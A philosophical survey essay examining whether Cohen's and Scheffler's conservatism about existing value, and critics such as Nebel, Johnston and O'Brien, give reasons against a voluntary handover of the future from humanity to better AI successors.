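In the draft that Harry discusses, Cohen warns readers not to expect him to say how far we should honour the truth in conservatism when it conflicts with other truths. He says philosophers like him care more about which ingredients should go into the cake than about the proportions. Harry, also a political philosopher, replies that how much one value matters compared with another is surely a philosophical question. The philosopher Thomas Hurka commented that Cohen had confused two claims, that philosophers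 have no interest in how values weigh against each other and that they have no interest in *exactly* how they do. Hurka thinks the first is plainly false of philosophers in general, but that the second may be right, because philosophical training may not make anyone better at such precise judgements. If Hurka is right, Cohen could have said whether the bias towards existing value is usually weak or strong without giving a figure. Because he didn't, anyone who uses his argument against the handover has to estimate how strong the bias is.

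Cohen says that other considerations can outweigh the bias. It may be right to accept a replacement that is good enough, but he thinks people should still lament what they have lost. Suppose that Jessie is now blind, deaf and in pain. The family may be right to have her put down and take the puppy, but if they feel only pleasure at the exchange, they have missed something. In a case like this, conservatism changes how people should understand their decision without changing the decision itself. The same could be true of the handover. Someone who accepts Cohen's view might still vote for it, but they could not think of humanity as Faggella's torch, because nobody has reason to mourn a torch once its flame has passed to another.

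Some valuable things also aren't meant to last. Cohen mentions bonfires and shooting stars, which by their nature change and disappear. We may be sorry when a bonfire burns out, but we don't wrong it by letting it burn out. A successionist might compare species to bonfires because nearly all species eventually die out, but the comparison seems weak. Humanity could continue for another million years and still be humanity, while a fire that burned forever would hardly count as a bonfire.

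Cohen's politics explain the remaining limits on the bias. The bias covers only things that have value, so he did not think injustice worth conserving. But an old and well-loved institution can be both valuable and unjust, and in such cases he says that justice always trumps the bias. This priority doesn't fit the threshold rule, since no margin, however large, would protect the unjust part of the institution.

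Cohen lets justice override the bias toward keeping existing valuable things, and this exception may be broader than it first appears. As a luck egalitarian, he thought justice requires us to remove inequalities that come from brute luck. Inborn talent is a matter of luck, so *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* argues that his own principles support some genetic enhancement of the less talented. McPherson, in *Existential Conservatism*, also finds Cohen's luck egalitarianism at odds with his conservatism. A successionist could make a similar argument from Shiller's suggestion that it might be unfair to create people with worse lives when we could create people with better ones. If that were an injustice, Cohen would have to let it override the bias. But luck egalitarians usually compare people who all exist, and successors whom humanity declines to create will never be worse off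 than anyone.

### Human beings as they are

Cohen briefly applied his conservatism to human beings. He imagines a man who has already replaced much of his body with artificial parts. The man inspects the flesh that remains, including some of his brain, and swaps any faulty parts for perfect artificial ones. Cohen calls this "surely a ghastly scenario", and takes people's reaction to it as a sign that "everybody is conservative to some degree". He attributes this to our belief that certain things are to be taken as they come.

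The example is weaker evidence than he suggests. Few people find a pacemaker ghastly, and those who recoil from the artificial brain parts may be worried that the man will lose consciousness or turn into someone else. Cohen calls the substitutes perfect, but readers may not believe it. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* also questions whether the scenario is ghastly. Still, the man is acting freely and on himself, so if something is wrong, his consent doesn't remove it. Likewise, a free vote for the handover wouldn't remove whatever is wrong with it.

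Cohen then asks whether wanting us to continue as we are means wanting to keep our negative features, even if, for example, genetic manipulation could eliminate envy. He answers that he would not want to eliminate *all* of our bad features, and conjectures that this is partly because they belong to the package that makes human beings "the particular valuable creatures that we personally cherish". He doesn't say that envy is good or that we should keep every bad trait.

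This objection still differs from the one about imperfection, which Shiller answered by saying that designers could give our successors any flaws that improve a life. On Cohen's view, a flaw might be worth keeping even if it improves nobody's life, because it is part of creatures we already value. Copying the flaw into a new creature would not preserve those creatures, just as copying an old statue's cracks into a new statue would not preserve the old one.

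Cohen uses his distinction between particular and personal value to separate two reasons to preserve human beings as they are. One is that they are creatures with a certain form of value. The other, which he calls our additional reason, is that "they are us". The word "our" seems deliberate, since anyone could have the first reason but only humans can say of human beings that they are us.

That additional reason depends on who "us" refers to. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* considers an individual reading, on which each person cherishes their own features, flaws included. On this reading, someone could object if a government forced them to take a drug that removed their envy. But it wouldn't cover genetic changes to future children, which seem to be the changes Cohen had in mind, because those children don't exist yet. So the paper also considers a collective reading, on which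 humans together value human nature because it is the result of their shared history. Only the collective reading gives much reason to oppose the handover, since the handover wouldn't alter the people alive to vote on it.

Neither of Cohen's reasons requires human nature to be the best nature or to have been inevitable. If humans had evolved to be more like lions or ants, and had still been valuable, his argument would have favoured keeping that nature instead. A successionist can therefore call human nature arbitrary without disagreeing with Cohen. It is less clear whether humanity itself can have particular value, as a statue can, or whether only individual people can.

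### What Cohen did not say about machines

These remarks concern artificial body parts and altered genes, not conscious machines that might succeed humans. Cohen does not argue in them that a machine could never be conscious or that an artificial life would be worth less than a human one, and his argument needs neither claim. The bias is meant for cases where the replacement is better, so a conservative can accept every assumption about the successors behind the handover and still have a reason to decline it.

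The bias is also no reason to oppose creating such machines alongside humanity. The sculptor's mistake was to destroy one statue to make another, and Cohen would not have objected if there had been enough stone for both. A conservative who opposes the handover might therefore welcome artificial minds that coexist with humans, provided humans go on having children.

If valuable artificial minds came to exist, the argument from particular value would cover them too. They could also have a reason of their own to continue, because they would see themselves as "us". Anyone who uses Cohen's argument to keep humanity must accept that it would also count against switching off those minds to make room for somewhat better humans.

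## Scheffler's case that what we value depends on a human future

Cohen's argument starts from valuable things, such as a statue or a college, while Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, starts from the people who care about them. *The Afterlife* was given as two lectures at Berkeley and later published in the book *Death and the Afterlife*. Scheffler argues that many of the things we care about now would matter less to us without the "collective afterlife". He doesn't believe that anyone lives on after dying, and uses the term for the continued life of other human beings after one's own death.

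### Valuing a thing and wanting it to last

People can believe that something is valuable without valuing it. Most of us would agree that medieval Korean pottery is valuable, but we don't lose sleep over it. According to Scheffler, a person who values something normally:

- believes that it is valuable;
- is liable to feel emotions about it that depend on how it fares, and feels that those emotions are deserved;
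- treats certain facts about it as reasons to act.

A collector who values a Korean bowl is upset when it cracks, thinks it makes sense to be upset, and sees the crack as a reason to call a restorer.

Scheffler claims that there is "something approaching a conceptual connection" between valuing a thing and wanting it to survive. If the collector didn't mind hearing that someone was about to smash the bowl, we would suspect she had never really valued it. He calls this tendency to want valued things to survive our conservatism about value. On its own, Scheffler's claim is weaker than Cohen's, because a person can want a bowl to survive and still be willing to exchange it for a better one.

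Even the weaker claim seems to have exceptions. Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, points out that childhood may be valuable, but wanting to remain a child forever would be misguided. He finds it more plausible that, conversely, anyone who wants to preserve a thing must value it. Scheffler allows for exceptions but thinks they must be very special cases. Childhood may not be one of them. Parents who don't want their daughter to be six forever would still be dismayed if she went straight from six to twenty, so they want her childhood to last as long as childhoods should. Similarly, whether valuing humanity involves wanting it to continue indefinitely depends on whether humanity is the sort of thing that ought to end at some point.

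### The asteroid

Suppose you will live a normal life, but thirty days after you die an asteroid will destroy the Earth. Scheffler asks how knowing this would affect you. He guesses that few people would be indifferent because they won't be there to see it, so we must care about more than our own experiences. He also guesses that few would weigh the loss of all future love and happiness against the end of torture and injustice before deciding whether the asteroid was bad news. He thinks this suggests that we don't simply want the best consequences, though he admits in a footnote that people might just be jumping to the conclusion that the asteroid's bad consequences would outweigh its good ones.

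The asteroid would also change people's plans. A scientist looking for a cure for cancer may be decades from finding one, so the asteroid will probably arrive first. Even if she found a cure tomorrow, it could help people only for a short time, whereas the main reason to look for it is to spare a great many people over a long period. Scheffler thinks any project with either of these features is vulnerable, including much scientific research, political activism and work on public infrastructure. He is less sure about novels and works of history, which have no practical goal but have an imagined audience. People would probably be less keen to have children, knowing that the children would die within thirty days of their parents. The asteroid would have the least effect on the pursuit of comfort and pleasure.

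One objection is that this shows nothing special about future people, since it is always pointless to pursue a goal one can't reach. Scheffler replies that the surprising thing is how people ordinarily behave, since cancer researchers work cheerfully even though they expect to die before their work pays off. Their work would become pointless if everyone else died soon after them, even though their own deaths don't make it so. He concludes that, in this respect, the survival of other people matters more to us than our own.

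### A world without children

The asteroid kills everyone you love, and horror at that could account for much of the reaction. To remove this complication, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), set in 2021, more than twenty-five years after the last recorded birth. Nobody in this world has to die early and nobody else will be born, so people who despair can't be grieving over their friends' early deaths or over particular future people. The case therefore isolates the loss of a human future, though not perfectly, because nations and traditions also end sooner than they otherwise would.

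In James's story, suicides increase and people lose interest in most things, including sex. The British government opens national porn shops in case fertility returns. The main character, an Oxford don, tries to enjoy books, music, food and wine, but mostly fails. Scheffler grants that a novelist's speculations have no special authority, but he finds them plausible. He thinks the damage would probably extend beyond projects with distant goals. People might see little point in keeping up a tradition or helping their nation to flourish. Even reading a good novel might be less rewarding if, as he suspects, our idea of a good life depends on seeing that life as part of a chain of generations.

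Some things would still matter. People in severe pain would want relief as much as ever, and friendship would probably remain important. Winning at Monopoly might matter to players as much as before, because it never mattered outside the game. Altshuler adds in *Bootstrapping the Afterlife* that some projects might become more urgent, such as protecting the African rhino from humans, since there would soon be no humans left to threaten it.

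The last human generation in the handover is in much the same position as the people in James's novel. Shiller thought such a generation need not despair, because it would have company. Scheffler considers the similar idea that people in the infertile world despair only because nobody will look after them in old age. He replies that they would still regard the end of humanity as a catastrophe if "thoughtfully preprogrammed caregiver robots" kept them comfortable. If he is right, Shiller's premise that present people would lose comparatively little from a voluntary extinction is doubtful, even when nobody suffers or goes without care.

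Scheffler also thinks that people who had always known they were the last generation would have lacked confidence in their activities from the start. He therefore doubts that people despair only because they had expected humanity to continue.

Unlike robot nurses, conscious successors could inherit human projects. If humanity hands the future to them, nobody will need a cure for human cancer, but they might well carry on with number theory. Scheffler says in a footnote that a new species of nonhuman persons might provide some consolation, though he doubts that it would seem to us as good as the survival of our own species. His predictions about an infertile world may therefore be too pessimistic when applied to a handover, and how much so depends on what the successors are like.

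### From a prediction to a reason

The afterlife conjecture is that people in an infertile world would lose confidence in the value of many activities, stop seeing reasons to take part in many familiar pursuits, and become emotionally detached from them. Valuing something involves all three of these elements (belief, reasons and emotions), so the conjecture is in effect that people would stop valuing much of what they now value. Scheffler limits the claim to "many" activities rather than "all", and he doesn't try to settle exactly which ones.

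This is a prediction about attitudes. It does not say that our activities would really be less worthwhile if humanity were about to end, or that we should make sure humanity survives. An argument from the prediction to a reason for action needs several further premises:

1. If people knew that humanity would soon end, they would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities.
2. They would be right, because the value of those activities does depend on a human future.
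3. We have reason to protect the value of our activities.
4. We can affect whether humanity survives.
5. So we have a reason to help humanity survive.

Scheffler supports the second premise with another thought experiment. People in an infertile world have lost interest in their activities, and an all-powerful being offers to help. It could give humanity a future again, or give people a drug that made them falsely believe humanity had one. Either would restore their interest, but he thinks we would not regard the two offers as equally good. Someone who took the drug would care about her work again, but from outside we would say she was mistaken to. We seem to think that the value of what we do depends on there actually being a human future, not only on our believing in one.

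Scheffler acknowledges that we might be wrong to think these activities would be less valuable in an infertile world. He finds this hard to believe about cancer research, and surely he is right. He is less certain about a historian who loses confidence in a planned study of Bulgarian military history. Perhaps the historian is mistaken, and the study would be just as valuable. Or perhaps his reaction shows that historical research was always valuable partly because of its place in a continuing human story. Scheffler is tempted by the second answer. A sceptic could point out that depression also makes people lose confidence in their work, and we don't usually conclude that they have discovered something about its value.

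Without the second premise, the argument supports much less. If the only problem were that the last generation would be miserable, a drug or a good therapist would solve it as well as a human future would.

The fourth premise looks safe, since Scheffler can cite climate change and nuclear proliferation as dangers we can do something about. But the conclusion gives us only a pro tanto reason to secure humanity's survival, which does not yet show that we *should*. A successionist will say that this reason is outweighed because, although the last generation's activities lose some of their value in the handover, all later generations of successors have better lives than humans would have had.

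Scheffler's second argument is that humanity's future matters to us in its own right, not only because other things we value depend on it. He imagines choosing between dying sooner while humanity survives and living longer as the only human being on Earth. He would without hesitation choose to die sooner, but largely because life alone would hardly be worth living. Niko Kolodny, who edited *Death and the Afterlife*, suggested a variant in which the longer life lasts into old age and humanity dies out when you do. Anyone who would still rather die sooner can't be choosing that to avoid being alone.

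### How much the imagined reactions show

Scheffler's case relies on guesses about how people would react. He concedes that these guesses may be unreliable, and explains that when he writes about what "we" would feel, he means himself and whoever shares his attitudes. No experiment appears to have tested the afterlife conjecture directly.

In the first part of a study described by PsyPost, the psychologist Uri Lifshin and his team looked for a correlation between believing in an immortal soul and accepting a prediction that the world will end. Lifshin's explanation was that such predictions are more threatening to people without that belief because they undermine those people's sense of immortality. This fits Scheffler's suggestion that people who expect to survive their own deaths might find the end of humanity less threatening. But a person can accept a prediction and still lose interest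 in their work, or reject it out of fear, so the study provides little evidence about whether activities would lose their value.

Even if the predictions are correct, their explanation may differ from Scheffler's. Cholbi argues that someone who thought only experiences had value could still be distressed by human extinction, because the last generation would have terrible experiences and miss out on good ones. A consequentialist could want humanity to continue because more time allows for more valuable lives. He adds that if we were deciding whether to prevent extinction and knew that future people's lives would be barely worth living, we would certainly weigh the consequences.

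This disagreement matters for the handover. If people dread extinction because the last generation would suffer, or because there would be fewer good lives, a comfortable last generation followed by happy successors should reassure them. Their dread counts against being replaced by something better only if they also care about humanity itself, as Scheffler believes. The infertility case can't show whether they do, because in James's novel nobody takes humanity's place.

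### Whether the concern is selfish

Scheffler infers from his cases that we are less egoistic than we suppose. Everyone now alive will be dead before very long, and world leaders do not treat this as a crisis. Yet people in the infertile world regard the absence of future strangers as a catastrophe.

Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt resist this inference in their comments on the lectures. According to Mark Johnston's review of the book in Boston Review, they think the cases reveal a self-interested reason to want humanity to continue, since its end would leave little in our own lives that we could value. Scheffler replies that it matters little whether we call this "egoism", since we would still depend heavily on people we will never meet.

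Whether our reason to care about humanity's survival is selfish matters, even if the word we use for it may not. Johnston notes that a selfish interest might be satisfied if humanity lasted only a few more generations, so it gives nobody much reason to care about the year 3000. If the reason were selfish, the loss of humanity would also be one more harm to the people alive at the time, and Shiller's argument already allows for such harms.

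Frankfurt also questions how many activities would lose their value. According to Altshuler, he thinks that whatever we value for its own sake would keep its value, so an artist could still find it enormously satisfying to produce a marvellous painting that almost nobody would live to see. Altshuler disagrees. He imagines Frankfurt alone on an island with a quill and a scroll, knowing that the sea will swallow the island shortly after his death. Frankfurt might still think philosophy valuable, but Altshuler asks whether he would bother to write a reply to Scheffler. He suspects that most of us would not, because writing is hard work and we do it for readers. This seems right about many writers, but the island lacks living readers as well as future ones, so the example doesn't show that writers need future readers in particular.

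Altshuler defends the conjecture but rejects the comparison between our own survival and humanity's. He argues that we can face death calmly because we chose our projects knowing that we would die. Nobody takes up a project that requires ten thousand years of personal effort. A fair comparison would be with immortal beings who suddenly discovered that they were mortal, and their projects might well collapse too. He thinks we care about the collective afterlife largely because we have adapted to mortality, and because something of us can continue in books, children and other people's memories.

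Johnston also wants a fairer test. In his example, everyone you care about is in a prison that someone will bomb in an hour. You can save them, but if you do, humanity will die out once they have lived out their natural lives. Many people would save their loved ones, which suggests that strangers in the future do not matter more to us after all. Others might let them die, but perhaps only because there would be so many future people. When Johnston tries to make the numbers equal, he no longer knows what he would choose.

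The handover doesn't threaten people's own lives or those of their loved ones, so it makes little difference whether humanity's future matters *more* than those lives. Altshuler's explanation is more relevant, because if people want a human future mainly so that someone will remember them and read their books, attentive successors might do nearly as well as human descendants.

### Johnston's Ponzi scheme

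In a Ponzi scheme, early investors get their returns only from the money of later ones, so the whole thing collapses when nobody new joins. Johnston argues that human life would resemble one if its value always depended on later generations. He thinks Scheffler is under pressure to accept something stronger than he says. It would hardly reassure us to know that humanity will survive if its future consists of Mafia-like families fighting across the galaxy. What we need, it seems, is a future that contains what Scheffler calls value-laden lives, in which people care about things and have good reason to. But then:

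1. A generation can live value-laden lives only if some later generation does.
2. Humanity will end eventually, so there will be a last generation.
3. No generation follows the last one, so it does not live value-laden lives.
4. Only the last generation follows the one before it, so that one doesn't either.
5. By repeating this step, we find that no generation ever has.

Since the conclusion is absurd and humanity will certainly end, Johnston rejects the first premise. He thinks plenty of things have value that doesn't depend on a future, such as helping people who are now in distress and the joy of eating, talking with friends, raising children and listening to music. Even the last generation could be thankful for what human beings had already enjoyed.

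Scheffler does claim that our whole notion of anything mattering is insecure unless humanity has a future, and Johnston's objection is powerful against that claim. It is much less powerful against the afterlife conjecture, which concerns many activities but not all. Suppose, for illustration, that half the value of each generation's life depends on how well the next generation's life goes, and the other half is independent of it. The last generation then has 50 per cent of the full value, the one before it has 75 per cent, and the one before that 87.5 per cent. A generation with ten more to follow has over 99.9 per cent, so the value of earlier generations' lives does not collapse.

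This picture also fits a reaction that Scheffler finds puzzling. In *Annie Hall*, Alvy Singer refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. We laugh because the end is billions of years away, but we might not laugh if it were coming within decades. Scheffler speculates that we can't fit such vast periods into our thinking about what matters. But if what we value depends only partly on later generations, there may be nothing to explain, because a distant end really would take almost nothing away from a life now.

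Partial dependence only partly supports opposing the handover. The last human generation would lose a good deal, but generations long before it would lose very little. And if a good future requires value-laden lives and not merely human ones, the successors might provide it. Seana Shiffrin's distinction between preserving what we value and preserving valuing itself makes this possibility clearer.

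### Love of humanity and three other reasons

In *Why worry about future generations?*, Scheffler (2018) gives four kinds of reason to want humanity to continue and flourish. He thinks some of our strongest reasons come from things we are already attached to, though he doesn't deny that we should also care about the welfare of future people.

Hilary Greaves explains the four kinds of reason in a review. *Reasons of interest* are based on the lectures' argument that many of our activities owe some of their value to humanity's survival. Most philosophers, for example, don't want to be writing in a private diary. *Reasons of love* come from love of humanity itself, since people are distressed at the thought of something they love being destroyed. *Reasons of valuation* concern other things that would disappear with us, such as beautiful singing, family celebrations and hilarious jokes. *Reasons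 of reciprocity* arise because later generations depend on us for their existence, and we depend on them for some of the value of our lives.

Some of these reasons count more strongly against the handover than others. If the successors sing and tell jokes, they might satisfy much of our reason of valuation, and they and we could depend on each other as we and human descendants would. Love is harder to satisfy, because a person who loves humanity wants humanity to survive, just as someone who loves a friend doesn't want a more amusing person to take the friend's place.

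Greaves doubts that the four reasons are a real alternative to the usual moral concern for future people. If reasons of interest are about improving our own lives, she finds it "somewhat grotesque" to give them much weight when the happiness of quadrillions of people is at stake. Scheffler rejects that reading and says we have an interest in future people's survival partly because they already matter to us. Greaves answers that, in that case, reasons of interest add nothing new. She thinks reasons of love and valuation mainly describe the fact that we care, without explaining why we should love humanity in the first place.

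That question is fair, but it may set too high a standard. People can explain what is good about their friends, but they don't have to show that their friends are better than everyone else's before the friendship gives them reasons. If love of humanity works like friendship, it is enough that humanity is worth loving. Greaves would prefer to start from the fact that future generations matter and treat our love and satisfactions as following from it. But if future generations matter because of the good lives they would have, successors with better lives would matter at least as much, and her account would give us no special reason to keep humanity.

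It is also unclear what must continue. Crocker (2021), on a personal blog, quotes Scheffler's statement that what matters to us is "the causal and temporal chain of generations". Crocker argues that we would and should care about later people for the same reasons even if our causal connection to them were very unfamiliar. If so, it may matter less than it first seems that humans would build their successors rather than give birth to them.

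### Attachment and acquaintance

Scheffler's later work also offers an explanation of the bias towards what already exists. Valuing a thing involves being attached to it, attachment requires some acquaintance with it, and nobody can have the necessary acquaintance with something that doesn't exist. His example is an antique rug that has been in his family for generations. He has reasons to look after it that don't apply to other antique rugs and that other people don't share.

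On this account, people can be attached to Cohen's old statue but not to the slightly better one that nobody has carved. This gives conservatives an answer to Bader, who asked why we shouldn't count in advance the bonus that a replacement will receive once it exists. The bonus comes from attachment, and nobody is attached to the replacement yet. A critic could still ask why we shouldn't count attachments we can foresee. Couples hoping for a baby often care about that child before it exists, although Scheffler might say that they value having children, which they have seen other people do, rather than that particular child.

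This explanation conflicts with Cohen's view that a tourist has as much reason as the sculptor to want the statue preserved. If the reason comes from attachment, a tourist who admires the statue but doesn't value it has less reason than the people who do, and a visitor from another galaxy may have little reason to want humanity preserved.

Like the AI successors, future human beings don't exist yet, so nobody is attached to them as individuals. Scheffler argues that our concern for them grows out of our attachments to things we know, such as humanity as it has been so far, and the singing and friendship that we hope later generations will enjoy. Humans deciding on the handover would have this attachment to humanity but, at first, none to the successors. That could change if the successors had lived among humans for some time before the vote, because some voters might by then count a few of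 them as friends.

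## Why existing things might deserve protection, and whether humanity is one of them

Cohen thinks the reason to keep an old statue lies in the statue itself, whereas Scheffler thinks it lies in our attachment to the statue. The difference matters for the handover because one explanation might apply to humanity when the other doesn't. Nebel thinks both explanations are flawed and proposes that we should keep the statue because keeping it is good for the statue.

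### Sandcastles, pleasures and lost books

Nebel uses the term "existential conservatism" for Cohen's view, which covers any existing thing with final value. Cohen argued that anyone who happily swaps such a thing for a slightly better one treats it as a mere container of value. Nebel thinks a person can make the swap without that mistake. Suppose you treasure a dress because it was Princess Diana's, and you lose it but gain another of her dresses that is valuable in the same way and to the same degree. It isn't obvious that you have much to regret, and you need not have thought of either dress as a container.

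A person can also care about things for their own sake without being a conservative. Quigley repeats Scheffler's example of Jill, a painter who wants to paint new pictures but has no particular interest in preserving art. He adds that she might destroy one of her own paintings to make another that she knows will be worse. Jill isn't trying to maximise beauty, but she doesn't share Cohen's bias either.

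Nebel then describes cases in which existential conservatism seems to recommend preserving things we have no reason to preserve. We may be sorry when rain washes away a sandcastle or a chalk drawing on the pavement, but we have no reason to make it last forever. Cohen could reply, as he does about bonfires, that such things disappear by nature, and perhaps a permanent chalk drawing would be worth less. But someone who lets the drawing go because permanence would make it less valuable seems to care mainly about how much value it has, which is the attitude Cohen criticises. Nebel thinks we would have no reason to preserve the drawing even if doing so left its value unchanged.

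Sensory pleasure is another awkward case for conservatism. A pleasant sensation is good in itself and exists while you are having it, yet you should exchange it for one that feels slightly better if you can. Nebel limits this claim to bare sensations. Parents who take pleasure in their children's achievements would not welcome an abrupt end to that pleasure, even for the greater pleasure of a good meal.

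Nebel's remaining case concerns things we have lost but could recover. The second book of Aristotle's *Poetics* no longer exists. Suppose we found a fake by the medieval philosopher Averroes, and could destroy it to get Aristotle's book back. Nebel thinks we would have reason to do so, but existential conservatism implies that we should keep the fake and gives us no reason to recover the original. Similarly, if All Souls had just become a Christian rock record label, Cohen would surely have wanted to reverse the change.

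Quigley thinks these examples are badly chosen. The record label is probably worth less than the college, so we can explain why we should restore the college without appealing to special loyalty. A fair test requires a replacement that is at least as valuable as the original. Quigley thinks we would still feel some pull towards the original even then. He reports that Cohen accepted that his own view favours the replacement and regarded this as a shortcoming.

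Cohen's best reply to the case of pleasure is to limit conservatism to things that merit being cared about as the particular things they are. Nobody cares about a sensation in that way, so the narrower view would not cover it. But we would then need to know which things merit such care and why, which is what we wanted the view to explain. Nebel says his objections aren't decisive.

Restoration also seems less troubling for Cohen's view when the replacements have lives of their own. Suppose the handover took place a century ago, and the successors, who are flourishing, find frozen human embryos but could bring humanity back only by dying out themselves. Cohen's view favours keeping the successors, and many people who would have voted against the handover might agree.

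### Valuable things that nobody values

On Scheffler's view, which Nebel calls attitudinal conservatism, we have reason to preserve valuable things that we value. This view deals well with the cases above. We aren't attached to bare sensations, we value a pavement drawing partly because it will fade, and we can remain attached to a lost book even though it no longer exists.

Nebel objects that attitudinal conservatism protects too little. He doesn't value opera or Slavic literature, but he thinks it would be wrong to let them perish if he could easily prevent it. Scheffler might say that their loss would harm people who do value them. Nebel answers with a case in which you lose something you value but gain a replacement that you come to value more, leaving you barely better off overall. He thinks that he should still protect the thing you value now, and that harm to you can't explain why,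 because you gain on balance. This doesn't seem to follow, because many people think that harming someone is wrong even if it brings them a slightly larger benefit later. If they are right, the harm of the loss could still explain Nebel's reason.

Scheffler has a harder time explaining why we should preserve things that nobody values. A great painting or an ecosystem might be worth preserving even if no one appreciated it. Scheffler also says that attachment requires acquaintance, so nobody can be attached to a distant planet or an untouched patch of wilderness. Nebel thinks we would still have reason not to destroy such a place to make way for a more beautiful one.

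The acquaintance rule is also hard to reconcile with the way people value parts of their heritage that disappeared long before they were born. If they are attached only to their thoughts about these things, it is unclear why they would have reason to restore the things themselves. And if a thought about something in the past can give someone a reason to restore it, a thought about something in the future might equally give them a reason to create it, and the bias towards what already exists would then disappear.

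Quigley replies that distant planets are a poor test. Cohen set out to explain a disposition that nearly everyone has, and few people worry about planets that nobody will ever see. Quigley notes that many people happily eat factory-farmed pigs, which have a far more secure claim to moral concern than planets do. Humanity also differs from a distant planet because billions of people are already attached to parts of it.

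Even so, attitudinal conservatism makes humanity's protection depend on what the voters care about. If Faggella's speeches persuaded them all to stop caring about humanity, this reason to protect it would disappear. A conservative who thinks those voters would be making a mistake needs a reason that doesn't depend on their attachment.

### What is good for the thing itself

Nebel traces the problem to a view of value that he associates with the philosopher G. E. Moore. On this view, goodness is like mass. Replacing a good thing with an equally good one loses no goodness, just as replacing a 3-gram object with another 3-gram object loses no mass. Nebel finds this view deeply unattractive. He thinks people matter for their own sakes, and that each person's good is a separate quantity that can't be merged with another's into a single total.

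He calls a thing "status-valuable" if it is worth caring about for its own sake. His object-affecting conservatism then runs roughly as follows:

1. If a thing is status-valuable, we have reason to want things to go well for it.
2. Continuing to exist is often good for such a thing.
3. Coming into existence is never better for a thing than not existing at all.
4. So we have a reason to preserve the existing thing for its sake, and no matching reason to create a replacement for the replacement's sake.

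Many philosophers accept the third premise about people, because if someone had never existed, there would have been nobody for whom that was worse. Although the premise may seem to imply that death isn't bad either, Nebel argues that death is bad for a person because it makes their life as a whole worse than a longer life would have been, and the person exists in both cases.

The view also gives plausible answers about fleeting things. Stopping a song halfway through may be bad for the performance, but extending it past its proper end isn't good for it. Pleasure is good for the person who feels it, but it isn't something whose own interests we should look after. The Nazi Party can fare well or badly, but it isn't worth caring about for its own sake. Restoration is a less clear case, because Averroes's book might have some claim of its own once it exists.

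Statues are the hardest case for Nebel's object-affecting conservatism. He thinks that chipping a sculpture is bad for the sculpture and that grinding it up is worse, but a critic can reply that these things are bad only for people who enjoy looking at it. If the critic is right, the view covers people and animals but not statues or colleges. Nebel doesn't insist that his view is true. He offers it only as a sufficient condition for having a reason to preserve something, and says that another conservative principle might cover the rest.

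Object-affecting conservatism, applied to individuals, gives little reason to refuse the handover. The people now alive get full lives, and it is no worse for future humans if they never exist. But the successors would also lose nothing if nobody built them, so Shiller can't base his case for replacement on the claim that existing would be better for them than never existing. He must also claim that an outcome with better lives is better even if it is better for no one.

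The view could favour keeping humans if things can be good or bad for humanity itself. Nebel thinks that ending a friendship is bad for the friendship, which is better if it lasts longer. If humanity is like a friendship, ending it would be bad for humanity even if every human being were content. If it is like a song, we would have to ask whether it had reached its proper end, and it is hard to see what that would be.

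### History and heritage

We may want to keep the old statue more for its age than for its existence. Jonathan Pugh, Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu test this in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* with two imaginary cases about Michelangelo. In the first, he can make a more beautiful statue, of Eve, only by destroying his *David* for its extremely rare material. Cohen thinks *David* should stay. In the second, he has enough material for both, but just after finishing Eve he thinks of a still better statue and needs Eve's material to make it. Destroying Eve seems much easier to justify than destroying *David*, although both statues exist and are beautiful. The difference seems to be that people have admired *David* for centuries.

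Developing this idea, Sass allows that consequentialists can count historical significance as part of a thing's value, but he suggests that our reason to preserve a historic thing may still be stronger than that value would lead us to expect. For example, an old bridge and a planned one might be equally valuable, even counting the old bridge's history, and we might still have more reason to keep the old one than to build the new one. He offers two non-consequentialist explanations. We may owe a cultural heritage recognition respect, which means giving proper weight in our decisions to the kind of thing it is. Or it may be a virtue to cultivate the right kind of connection with a heritage.

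A heritage need not be our own to deserve protection. Sass mentions the Pyramids, whose destruction people would widely regard as a tragedy even though the civilisation that built them is long gone. He also thinks the reason to preserve a site might be stronger if the site matters to a living culture, as the burial grounds of a present-day indigenous people do.

A defender of Cohen can reply that a day-old baby has almost no history, yet it would be monstrous to replace her with another baby who would have a slightly better life. So history can't explain all of our loyalty to people, even if it explains much of our loyalty to statues.

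Humanity has a very long history, and its successors would begin with almost none of their own. Still, respecting a heritage doesn't always require more people of the same kind. We can respect ancient Egypt by looking after the Pyramids, without bringing back the pharaohs. If humanity's historical significance is the only reason against the handover, successors who maintained human archives and buildings might do most of what that reason requires. They would do less of it if the heritage includes living traditions, since archives alone can't keep a tradition alive.

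### An ending compared with a beginning

In Cohen's examples, many things change at once. O'Brien's *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021) argues that our judgements about those examples don't favour Cohen's view over ordinary theories of value. It then offers a case that does favour his view, at least for people who share his attitude.

Quigley describes a simplified version of this case, called Mirrored Histories, in which time has no beginning or end. In one history, a valuable thing has always existed, and at a certain moment it ceases to exist. In the other, the same thing comes into existence at that moment and lasts forever. It exists for equally long in both, and nothing replaces it in either. If the first history seems worse, this may be because losing a valuable thing is bad in a way that its not having existed yet is not.

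We might prefer the history in which the thing still has a future because we would like to be around to enjoy it. O'Brien rules out this explanation by giving the person choosing the same experience in both histories. In one, the thing appears just before this person becomes conscious, and in the other, it disappears just after they lose consciousness, so it exists throughout their conscious life in both.

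Suppose the valuable thing is humanity. In one history, humanity has always existed and dies out in 2200, and in the other it first appears in 2200 and never dies out. Anyone who finds the first history worse, after setting aside their own stake in it, has some reason to think humanity's end would be a loss in itself.

Quigley grants that the case may isolate a real intuition, but he doubts that it is the one most people have. Cohen claimed that everyone sane is conservative to some degree, yet we would hardly question the sanity of someone who said that only the length of time matters and that the mirrored histories are equally good. O'Brien can accept this, because the case tests whether Cohen's view has any support of its own, not whether it explains everything we feel about old colleges. But the case involves no replacement, so even someone certain that endings are bad can't learn from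 it whether a somewhat better successor would make up for the ending.

### Features that warrant conservation

*Warrants to conserve* (2021) finds four explanations in Cohen's work for why we shouldn't sacrifice existing valuable things. It criticises three and develops the remaining one into what it calls a deflationary proposal, which relies on only one type of value. On this proposal, certain ordinary properties of a thing, or the value it has because of them, directly warrant conserving it.

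A good joke deserves a laugh because it is funny, and we don't need a special kind of value to explain that. Similarly, a cathedral may deserve conservation just because of its stonework. If so, we don't have to give it extra weight for already existing, so we don't have to defend status quo bias, the tendency to favour whatever is already the case. This proposal could also explain why we let sandcastles go, if the features that make a sandcastle delightful are reasons to enjoy it but not to conserve it.

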